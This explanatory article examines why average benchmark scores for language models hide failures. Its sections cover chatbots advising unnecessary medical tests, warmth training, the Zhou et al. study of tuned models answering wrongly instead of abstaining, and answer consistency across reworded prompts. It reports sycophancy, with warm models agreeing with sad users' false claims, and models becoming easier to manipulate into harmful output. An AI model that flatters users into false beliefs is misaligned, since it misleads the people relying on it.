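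In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while it got better at questions that require combining several facts. An average of the two scores would have changed less than either score did.

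McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for comparing two models on the same questions, doesn't reveal specific failures. It checks whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. With 60 gains and 50 losses, it would find no significant difference, although 110 answers had changed between right and wrong. To find the faults, someone has to go through the questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

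### Unnecessary care in two topics

Doctors often order tests and treatments that patients don't need. An unnecessary scan for back pain, for instance, may show a harmless bulging disc and lead to worry and further treatment. The Choosing Wisely campaign publishes lists of such tests and treatments. In a 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and colleagues used 15 of the campaign's recommendations to test six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

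For each recommendation, the researchers wrote ten scenarios in which the patient didn't need the test or treatment and five in which the patient did, according to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*. A young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may need one. Each model went through all 225 scenarios three times, and together the models gave 4,050 answers, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях*.

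When care was unnecessary, the models advised it in 5.4% of answers. When it was necessary, they advised against it in 0.6%. But the unnecessary advice was very unevenly spread. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the design of the study:

| Topic | Answers where care was unnecessary | Answers that advised it anyway | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound of small thyroid nodules | 180 | 77 | 42.8% |
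| Routine electrocardiogram (ECG) | 180 | 51 | 28.3% |
| The other 13 topics | 2,340 | about 18 | about 0.8% |
| All 15 topics | 2,700 | about 146 | 5.4% |

Two topics therefore account for nearly nine in ten of these errors. In eight of the others, no model recommended anything unnecessary. The 5.4% average is about seven times too high for most of the topics and far too low for the two with most of the errors.

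The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* quotes Laban's warning that, on identical cases, rates of unnecessary testing ranged from below 10% to 80% across models. Each topic is only a fifteenth of the test, so moving from 10% to 80% on one topic would raise a model's overall rate of unnecessary advice by less than five points. Asking the same model again would rarely have exposed the problem either, since Ariel says in ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק* that models seldom changed their recommendation across the three runs.

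Some of the answers that the study marked wrong may be defensible. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology disagree about ultrasound for thyroid nodules smaller than a centimetre, so a model marked wrong may have been following the other body's guidance. Most of the ECGs counted as unnecessary were for patients who reported palpitations, a symptom that often leads doctors to order one. The answer key is also ageing. According to *American Family Physician and Choosing Wisely*, the campaign ended in 2023 and the American Academy of Family Physicians no longer updates the recommendations. Ariel thinks the models make mistakes mainly where doctors hesitate. Even so, patients with the same small nodule could get opposite advice depending on which chatbot they asked.

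The team used single, standardised prompts in English, so the results may not carry over to real conversations. The researchers also did not test whether the models would change their advice if an anxious patient insisted on a scan. An AI system graded the answers first, and doctors then checked the results and settled disputed cases.

Rates of unnecessary care also depend heavily on how the chatbots are tested. Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* describes another study, in which ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek diagnosed patients more accurately than human doctors but recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases. This rate is hard to compare with Ariel and colleagues' because the study covered whole consultations, which give a chatbot many chances to order something the patient doesn't need, while each of Ariel and colleagues' scenarios concerned a particular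 test or treatment. But a benchmark that scored only the diagnosis would have ranked these chatbots above the doctors and missed the unnecessary tests.

### Warmer models with the same general scores

Many developers train their chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This training changes a model's weights but barely changes their number, so a difference in size can't explain the results.

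All five models became less accurate. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Those rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions from MedQA, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimated an average rise of 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.

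The warm models did about as well as the originals on two general benchmarks, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge) and GSM8K (a set of mathematical word problems). The exception was the smallest model, Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU but scored about the same on GSM8K. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A buyer who checked only these results would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the other four models.

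MedQA is also a standard benchmark, and the change did show up on it, but Ibrahim and colleagues had modified it. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they reworded the exam questions as ordinary queries about a relative, such as "my brother, a 15-year-old", and let the models answer in their own words. That may be part of why the errors appeared there and not on MMLU. The researchers don't know exactly which features of a task make the errors appear.

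The damage was worse when the user was sad or mistaken. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 points when the message contained both a wrong answer and an emotional statement. If a sad user said the Earth was flat, a warm model might say it was sorry the user felt low and then agree. Ordinary benchmark questions don't include users' feelings or mistaken opinions, so they can't trigger this failure.

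Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The results ranged from a 3-point rise in errors to a 13-point fall, so additional training alone doesn't explain the increase. Instructing a model to be warm, with no training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

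GPT-4o both wrote the training replies and graded the answers, though the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human ones. They left out most questions that a model declined to answer, so we can learn little about abstention from the figures. The models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more careful methods to make a chatbot friendly.

The choice of training data may also matter. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output, a problem that didn't appear in Ibrahim and colleagues' check of refusals. They also report that training on conversations in which a disagreeable user receives a warm, calming reply reduced the problem in experiments on four models, which suggests that warmth isn't the whole cause.

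### When averages still help

An average is still a good way to shortlist models. In Zhu's study, average scores predicted results on work-like tests fairly well, and a model that does badly on almost everything is unlikely to be excellent at one hard task. General test scores seem to be informative about doctors too. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a general knowledge assessment were less likely to receive low-value care.

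General scores also predict medical safety to some extent. ZDNet Korea reports that, across the 31 systems in the Stanford and Harvard study, safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 0.64 with LMArena scores. Each accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety. But none of the benchmarks the researchers checked was related to how completely a system recommended the necessary care, and omissions made up most of the severe errors.

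If one model is better than another on every kind of question, any average will rank the two correctly. Otherwise, whether the ranking holds in use depends on how closely the test's mix of questions matches the mix in use. In the drug-interaction example, the new version is better overall only when interactions make up less than about 13% of the questions. In a hospital pharmacy where half the questions concern interactions, the old version would answer 69% of all questions correctly and the new one about 65%.

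The ranking also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Even on the original mix, where 5% of the questions are about interactions, the old version does less harm overall if a wrong answer about an interaction is more than about three times as harmful as a wrong answer to a routine question.

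## Did larger and better-tuned models become less reliable?

A model can become more accurate but harder to rely on if its remaining errors are harder to foresee or spot. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) that this had happened to the leading models of the time. Their study, the best-known statement of the claim, shows that newer models left far fewer questions unanswered and still made errors on easy questions. Whether that made the models less reliable overall depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

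The paper opens with the example of addition. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so people didn't use them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which encouraged people to trust them with arithmetic, but those models could still get 3,913 + 92 wrong.

### Design of the study

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BLOOM series, built by the open scientific project BigScience. Known parameter counts ranged from 350 million to 176 billion. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text. Others were tuned, meaning their developers had also trained them to follow instructions and, in many cases, to produce answers that people rated highly.

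The questions came from five domains, each with its own measure of difficulty:

| Domain | Task | Questions | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | More carrying |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | More letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | Less well-known cities |
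| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | About 1,500 | Human ratings of difficulty |
| Transforms | Edit or reformat information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | 730 | Longer text and more changes to it |

To put these measures on one scale, the researchers asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, then converted each measure into the percentage of people expected to fail. Turning "efe" into "fee" scores 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores 97. The scale suits a study of whether users can foresee errors, because it records what people expect. But few questions in some domains count as easy on it. For example, naming the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto scores 92.

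The researchers asked the models each question in 15 natural phrasings, taken from or based on textbooks, exams and websites. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so software used simple rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and admissions of ignorance, but also any output that wasn't an answer.

### Errors on easy questions

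Zhou and colleagues use the term difficulty concordance for how closely a model's failures follow human ideas of difficulty. A model with perfect concordance would get everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Users could learn that level and give the model only easier tasks.

In almost every case, accuracy fell as questions got harder, so people's sense of difficulty helped predict a model's success. But the models also failed on questions that people found very easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, after an adjustment for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

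The tuned models had lower difficulty concordance than the raw ones, but this may be less of a problem than it sounds. If a model gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, and its successor gets 90% and 60%, the successor is at least as good on both. But its accuracy falls less steeply with difficulty, so its concordance can be lower. The low accuracy on easy questions is better evidence of a problem than the lower concordance.

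Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused this by adding more difficult material to the training data, which then dominates what the model learns. They did not test this explanation.

### Fewer avoided questions and more wrong answers

Raw models often produced no usable answer, while tuned models nearly always answered, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Some questions that earlier models had avoided now got correct answers, but many got plausible wrong ones. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* quotes José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, as saying that this means "more correct, but also more incorrect" answers. The LLaMA series changed in the same direction, though less sharply.

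A cautious model would avoid more questions as they got harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak and scattered signs of this, and the share of wrong answers usually rose faster than the share of avoided questions. The models also got easy questions wrong, so except in a few cases such as GPT-4's science answers, users had no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely.

To track the change, the researchers calculated the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers instead of avoided questions. They call this ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge:

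share of failures that are wrong = incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

This share rose strongly with training computation, but it is easy to misread because it does not reflect the total number of failures. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong has a share of 100%, while one that gets 10 right, avoids 45 and gets 45 wrong has a share of only 50%, despite giving nine times as many wrong answers. The number of wrong answers therefore matters too. It rose considerably with training computation among raw models and did not fall among tuned models.

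### Stability across phrasings

Tuning did make models more robust to changes in wording. The researchers measured the probability that a model's answer stayed in the same category when they rephrased the question. They averaged the probability for correct answers with the probability for all other answers, so a model that failed consistently could also count as stable. Raw GPT-3 and all the LLaMA models were highly sensitive to wording, even on plain addition. The tuned GPT models were much steadier, but still varied at some levels of difficulty. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that rewording still causes failures in later models.

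Choosing a good phrasing didn't remove the problem. Some phrasings produced fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who chose a phrasing by testing it on hard questions could get worse answers to easy ones.

### Whether people notice the errors

Wrong answers would matter less if users caught them. In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed people questions with the models' outputs and asked them to mark each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The researchers were most concerned about wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

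Such mistakes were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. In the other domains, people accepted wrong answers at almost every level of difficulty. They could tell when a question was hard, but they didn't reject many more of the answers. Futurism reports that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time.

The researchers conclude that relying on human oversight is hazardous where accuracy is critical. But their participants were mostly non-experts recruited online and paid £9 an hour. A pharmacist checking a list of drugs would probably catch more errors. The result applies better to people who use a chatbot because they don't know the subject.

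### The cost of a wrong answer

Correct answers also increased as models grew and developers tuned them. To decide whether the newer models are less reliable, we therefore need to say how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Here is an invented example with 100 questions, in which a correct answer earns one point and an avoided question earns nothing:

| | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points |
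|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 55 | 5 | 35 | 25 |
| Newer model | 70 | 5 | 25 | 45 | −5 |

The newer model is better than the older one only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 points. Someone solving a crossword can immediately check whether a suggested word fits, so the penalty for a wrong suggestion is small. For a nurse looking up a dose, the penalty could be far more than three points, which would make the newer model worse than no model at all.

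Zhou and colleagues group their results in two ways. The first counts only correct answers as successes. The second counts correct and avoidant answers together, under the label "prudent", so a model that never answered anything would get a perfect prudence score. Most users want something in between, where avoiding a question is better than answering it wrongly but worse than answering it correctly.

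In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) says, as Pan and colleagues do, that reliability depends on what counts as a failure and on the conditions of use, and adds that both can differ between users. Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often users will encounter them. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhou and colleagues chose questions over a wide range of difficulty, including sums with 100 digits. That is a good way to find where models fail, but the resulting percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

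The early models' avoidance also makes them look more cautious than they were. A raw model continues text, so it might respond to a sum by writing another sum, as a maths worksheet would. This does little harm, because nobody would mistake it for an answer, but it doesn't mean that the model recognised a question it couldn't handle. Zhou and colleagues found that admissions of ignorance made up a larger share of the avoidance in tuned models. This shift was inconsistent, and too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance. Still, some models may have become more willing to admit ignorance even as they avoided fewer questions.

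### Size or tuning?

The GPT series can't show how much of the change came from size. The four raw GPT-3 models differ in parameter count but trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size. The next three models have the same 175 billion parameters as the largest of those four, but OpenAI had tuned them. With GPT-4, OpenAI changed the tuning again and didn't disclose the size. Avoidance nearly disappeared in GPT-4, but this could have come from either tuning or size.

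LLaMA and BLOOM allow a better comparison because some of their models come in pairs, one raw and one tuned, with the same parameter count and initial training. LLaMA has three such pairs and BLOOM has six. The largest BLOOM pair is slightly uneven because the researchers had to compress the tuned model's weights to fit it on their machines. Tuned models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. Size can't explain the difference, since it is the same within each pair.

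The study provides stronger evidence against the tuning methods of the time than against size. The researchers plotted errors against training computation, not parameter count. The largest BLOOM model has two and a half times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA model but took less computation to train. Errors may also have risen among raw models partly because larger ones more often write something that looks like an answer.

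Zhou and colleagues note that developers had usually penalised answers that hedged or sounded uncertain, and they suggest training models to decline at the right moments instead. In specialised fields such as medicine, a separate AI system could check answers and reject doubtful ones.

### Criticisms and the authors' follow-up

All 32 models are now outdated, and they were already ageing when the study appeared, because the journal received it in June 2023 and took more than a year to publish it. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four outside academics, who mostly praised the work. Two of them thought OpenAI's o1, then two weeks old, might behave differently because it had been trained to reason before answering. Pablo Haya tried its preview version on the paper's examples and saw a significant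 improvement on problems GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner also objected to the choice of tasks. Anagrams, long additions and geographical puzzles are particularly hard for language models, and he doubted that many people use the models for them.

In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues gave examples of the same problems in o1-preview, the smaller o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The o1-preview model unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for 50 to more than 140 seconds before giving a wrong answer.

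The researchers call these examples anecdotal and chose them to illustrate the failures, so the examples show that the problems still existed but not how common they were. The examples of sensitivity to wording are even weaker evidence, because three of the four models ran in ordinary chat services, where a changed answer may have been due to chance rather than the new wording.

Several of the same researchers then looked for a better way to predict failures. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated more than 16,000 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, scientific knowledge and the amount of material to process. They then tested 15 models to estimate their abilities on the same scales. This lets them predict, for instance, that a model will fail a question that demands more logic than the model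 is capable of, even if the question needs little knowledge. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than the standard methods they tried, especially for unfamiliar tasks. Failures that look random on a single scale of human difficulty may therefore be partly predictable. In the three model families tested, size largely determined scores for knowledge, while training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic and mathematics.

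### Do errors on easy questions persist?

Later studies have tested parts of the argument on newer models. In January 2025, Vendrow and colleagues tested models on benchmarks they had corrected, and almost every model made mistakes on almost everything except the simplest arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils. It correctly worked out that the answer was exactly 737, then rounded up to 738 because a school can't hire part of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models were asked which of two events happened second, and they named the first event more than 85% of the time.

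But these errors became less common as models became more capable, which counts against the broad claim in Zhou and colleagues' title. The table gives average error rates on the corrected text benchmarks:

| Developer | Smaller or less capable model | Error rate | Larger or more capable model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 4.02% | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 6.88% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.40% |

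The Llama pair gives the clearest evidence about size, since OpenAI hasn't published the parameter counts of its two models. The larger Llama made less than half as many errors as the smaller one on questions that are easy by current standards. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) also found that models sometimes solve a hard problem but fail an easier one, though the most consistent model, GPT-4, scored 92.2% for consistency.

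Zhou and colleagues had to judge difficulty mostly by people's expectations. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used exam results instead. They gave models 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, which have public error rates for a large share of the country's candidates. When the models had to answer with little or no reasoning, most got fewer than one question in ten right, and larger models gained mainly on the easier questions. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had gained mainly on the harder ones.

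With reasoning switched on, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right, making only about two errors. But reasoning sometimes led models to fail questions they had answered correctly without it. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 32B did this on 11 of the 204 questions that nearly half or more of the candidates got right, and two other models did so on seven and four. Park and colleagues also found that models with similar overall scores could fail very different questions, with some missing those that candidates found hard and others missing those that candidates found easy.

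It isn't clear whether reasoning makes failures easier for people to foresee. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models on deliberately confusing computer code. Reasoning models tended to struggle on the same tasks as human programmers, though the correlation was weak (about 0.24 to 0.30). Other models showed no such tendency. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), by contrast, the match between human difficulty and one OpenAI model's predicted difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned for longer. A weaker match can be an improvement if it comes from solving problems that people find hard.

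Researchers can still find simple questions that recent models get wrong. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 common-sense questions, and all eight got the same three wrong on every attempt. Its designers meant the questions to be trivial for people, but didn't test any people on them. The gap between people and models is much larger for images. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting shapes, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Both tests were designed to find weaknesses, so they can't show how often such failures occur in everyday use.

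Current models also seem able to reject questions they shouldn't answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 flawed problems in three successive runs. An engineer who tried it only once could have seen it miss seven flaws or only one.

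## Do larger models answer the same way when a question is repeated or reworded?

Within a model family, larger models usually get more questions right on every attempt, whether the questions are repeated or reworded. But training also affects consistency, and two models with the same parameter count can differ a lot. Ordinary benchmark accuracy doesn't measure consistency, because it normally comes from asking each question once, in one wording.

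### The chance of success on each question

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model has some chance of getting any given question right. Accuracy on a test estimates the average of these chances, but it doesn't show how they vary from question to question.

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of success on every question. Model B always gets 90% of the questions right and always gets the other 10% wrong. Both score about 90% on an ordinary test, but they differ when someone asks each question ten times:

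| | Accuracy | Questions right ten times out of ten | Questions right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A gets all ten attempts right on only 35% of the questions, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.35. If p is the chance of success on a question, and the attempts are independent, then:

accuracy = average of p

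pass^k = average of p^k

Researchers introduced pass^k for testing agents. It is the share of questions that a model gets right on all k attempts, so it measures whether correct answers are consistent. A related measure, reliable@k, requires correct answers to k different versions of a question. It measures robustness if the versions differ only in wording.

Which model is better depends on whether anything checks the answers. If a program can spot a wrong answer and ask again, model A will solve almost everything, while model B will never solve the last 10%. If nobody checks, model B is safer to use repeatedly. Its failures are also easier to find, because asking each question once exposes all of them.

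### Repeating the same question

*Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025) asked three chatbots whether each of 40 sentences was grammatical, and repeated every question ten times. ChatGPT-4 changed its answer less often than ChatGPT-3.5 or Google's Bard. It was slightly more accurate than 80 human participants (80% against 76%), but it switched from its previous answer more often than they did (12.5% of the time against 9.6%).

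Dentella and colleagues treat their 2023 comparison of three chatbots as a test of size. They list ChatGPT-4 as having 1.5 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not published its parameter count. The chatbots also differed in their training, so the result doesn't show that size made ChatGPT-4 answer more consistently.

A model can also answer consistently without being accurate. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran three models 100 times on each of 608 medical cases, using five prompts. They found no correlation between how similar the answers were in meaning and how accurate the diagnoses were. Llama 3.2 1B, with only a billion parameters, gave the most similar answers across prompts.

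Users can often turn off the random choice of tokens, so that the model always picks the most probable one. This removes most of the variation between runs. Some remains because the software that runs the model can produce slightly different results each time. When researchers reran four models on GSM8K with this setting, 1.2% to 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

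### Small changes to instructions

IFEval, a common test of instruction following, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. Leading models now score above 90%. For *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Jianshuo Dong and colleagues built a stricter version called IFEval++. A language model wrote nine close variants of each prompt, which the researchers call cousin prompts:

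- Three reword the prompt but ask for the same thing.
- Three add a compatible requirement, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The program still scores only the original requirements.
- Three change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, or ask for the same format in a different task.

Another model, which had access to the scoring code, checked the variants for mistakes. In trials, it caught more than 99% of the errors the researchers had planted.

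A model passes a case under reliable@10 only if it succeeds on the original prompt and all nine variants. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts but 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative fall of 18.3%. It was still the best of the 46 models tested. The smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Rewording accounts for only part of these falls. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the variants with added requirements and 88.7% for those with changed details. Some variants are slightly different or harder tasks, so the 18.3% figure overstates how much rewording alone lowers GPT-5's performance.

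The size of the drop also depended heavily on the requirement. Across six strong models, the success rate for including a title fell only from 99.1% on individual prompts to 96.0% on complete sets of ten, while the rate for writing entirely in capital letters fell from 79.7% to 38.7%.

Dong and colleagues also ran the original prompts ten times each on four models, with random token choice switched on. This lets us compare repeating a prompt with varying it:

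| Model | Accuracy | Right on ten repeats (pass^10) | Right on ten versions (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

If Llama 3.3 had a 92.1% chance of success on every prompt, like model A, it would pass all ten repeats on only about 44% of prompts. It did so on 85.6%, so it is much closer to model B and mostly fails on the same prompts each time. Repeating a prompt is a poor substitute for testing variants of it, because all four models did worse on the variants than on the repeats, even though the researchers had switched off random token choice for the variants.

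Larger models generally did better on reliable@10, but Qwen 3 14B beat Qwen 3 32B despite scoring lower on the original prompts. Dong and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering once a model is large enough, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that. The models also reasoned before answering by default, and more reasoning made Qwen 3 32B less reliable, so the exception may have more to do with that model's reasoning than with its size.

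The test uses English prompts, and most of its requirements are about format. It doesn't check whether the text is any good, so a nonsensical blog post of the right length could pass.

### Models with similar accuracy

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, estimated a model's chance of answering each question correctly across different wordings. They call this chance the question's accessibility, and the set of chances for a benchmark the model's accessibility profile. They tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks, using at least five wordings of each question. A language model wrote the alternative wordings, and other models removed those that changed the meaning. People checked 1,072 pairs of wordings, and their judgments matched the automated ones for 97% to 98% of the pairs.

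A model's reliable share is the share of questions it gets right in every wording tested. On the word problems in GSM8K, four models scored within 2.8 points of each other, but their reliable shares differed by up to 11.1 points.

Faghih and colleagues compare whole profiles by plotting a reliability curve, which shows the share of questions on which a model reaches at least a given success rate. Model A's curve would stay at 100% up to a success rate of 90% and then drop to zero, while model B's would stay flat at 90%. The area under each curve is the model's average success rate, which is 0.9 for both. Faghih and colleagues prove that when two curves have equal areas and cross once, as these do, the model whose curve is higher at high success rates (here, model B) does at least as well whenever every attempt must succeed, and the other does at least as well whenever one success is enough.

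Real models with similar average accuracy can also differ in how consistently they answer reworded questions. On BFCL, a test of whether models call software tools correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen 3 1.7B had nearly the same average success rate across wordings. GPT-5.4 mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings of a question, but 6.8 points behind when one success was enough. On the questions it could solve at all, Qwen needed an average of 1.92 attempts to get a right answer, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4 mini.

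Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average success rates were within two points of each other. In 53% of these pairs, each model scored higher on one of the two measures, but most of the differences were small. The models differed by more than two points on both measures in only 11 pairs.

Ranking all the models by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by reliable share. Accuracy was less useful for comparing models with similar scores. In 40 of the 164 pairs with accuracies within three points of each other, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share, although the difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those 40.

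Some of this variation could have come from chance rather than the wording. To check, the researchers gave four models questions from three benchmarks, repeating some wordings and changing others. Changing the wording caused more disagreement than repeating it in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, when Qwen 3 8B answered a question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wording.

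The wordings may not match what real users type, and five to ten versions can't cover every way to ask a question. Testing more wordings could show that some questions now counted as reliable are not.

### Faults in the scoring program

A model can appear unreliable because the scoring program can't read its answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a clear example from an audit of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, using five kinds of prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, one prompt told the model to reason step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line, but the scoring program looked for the letter at the start of the reply.

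Many replies began with words such as "The" or "Looking", so the program marked them wrong regardless of the answer that followed. Average accuracy for five models appeared to fall from 79.6% on the other prompts to 14.2%, and all five scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Almost all of the apparent failure came from the scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same replies in two ways. The first method searched each reply for phrases such as "Final answer: B" and brought average accuracy back to 75.5%. The second added "Final answer:" to each reply and made the model choose a letter, which brought average accuracy to 80.8%. The first method worked less well for Qwen 2.5 7B, partly because that model sometimes repeated a letter until it reached the length limit.

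IFEval had similar faults before Dong and colleagues corrected it. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checking program accepted only responses with fewer than six. Another required the symbol "#", but the program could count only letters. A model of any size could therefore fail despite following either instruction correctly.

### When size helps and when training matters more

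Moving to a larger model in the same family usually brings steadier answers. Faghih and colleagues compared models with the next size up in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 families. (OpenAI hasn't published parameter counts for the three GPT-4.1 models.) The table averages nine or ten of these steps for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accuracy: smaller model | Accuracy: next size up | Reliable share: smaller model | Reliable share: next size up |
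|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.0% | 94.6% | 67.7% | 81.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 64.8% | 77.3% |
| BFCL | 69.7% | 76.3% | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| MMLU | 67.2% | 75.3% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 50.9% | 15.5% | 22.5% |

On GSM8K, the reliable share rose by more than accuracy in all ten steps. But on MMLU, the success rate fell on 19% of questions, while it rose on 35%. Some of these changes are probably noise, since just rerunning a model on GSM8K changed the success rate on about 6% to 12% of questions.

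An earlier study by the same group, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), found a similar pattern in six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate and answered reworded questions more consistently. Letting the models reason at length also helped, but many answers still changed.

Comparing models from different families is harder, partly because weak models can be consistently wrong. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently models answered reworded questions. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated (0.79) among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters but negatively correlated (−0.51) among those with up to 15 billion, so consistent answers from a small model aren't necessarily a good sign.

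Karmakar and Chatterjee avoided this problem by measuring changes in accuracy. For each of ten models, they took the gap between its best and worst accuracy across four prompts, leaving out the one that had caused the scoring fault. The correlation between this gap and parameter count ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the five benchmarks, with positive values meaning that larger models were more sensitive to the prompt. None was statistically significant, but with only ten models a correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be significant, so the results don't rule out a moderate effect of size in either direction.

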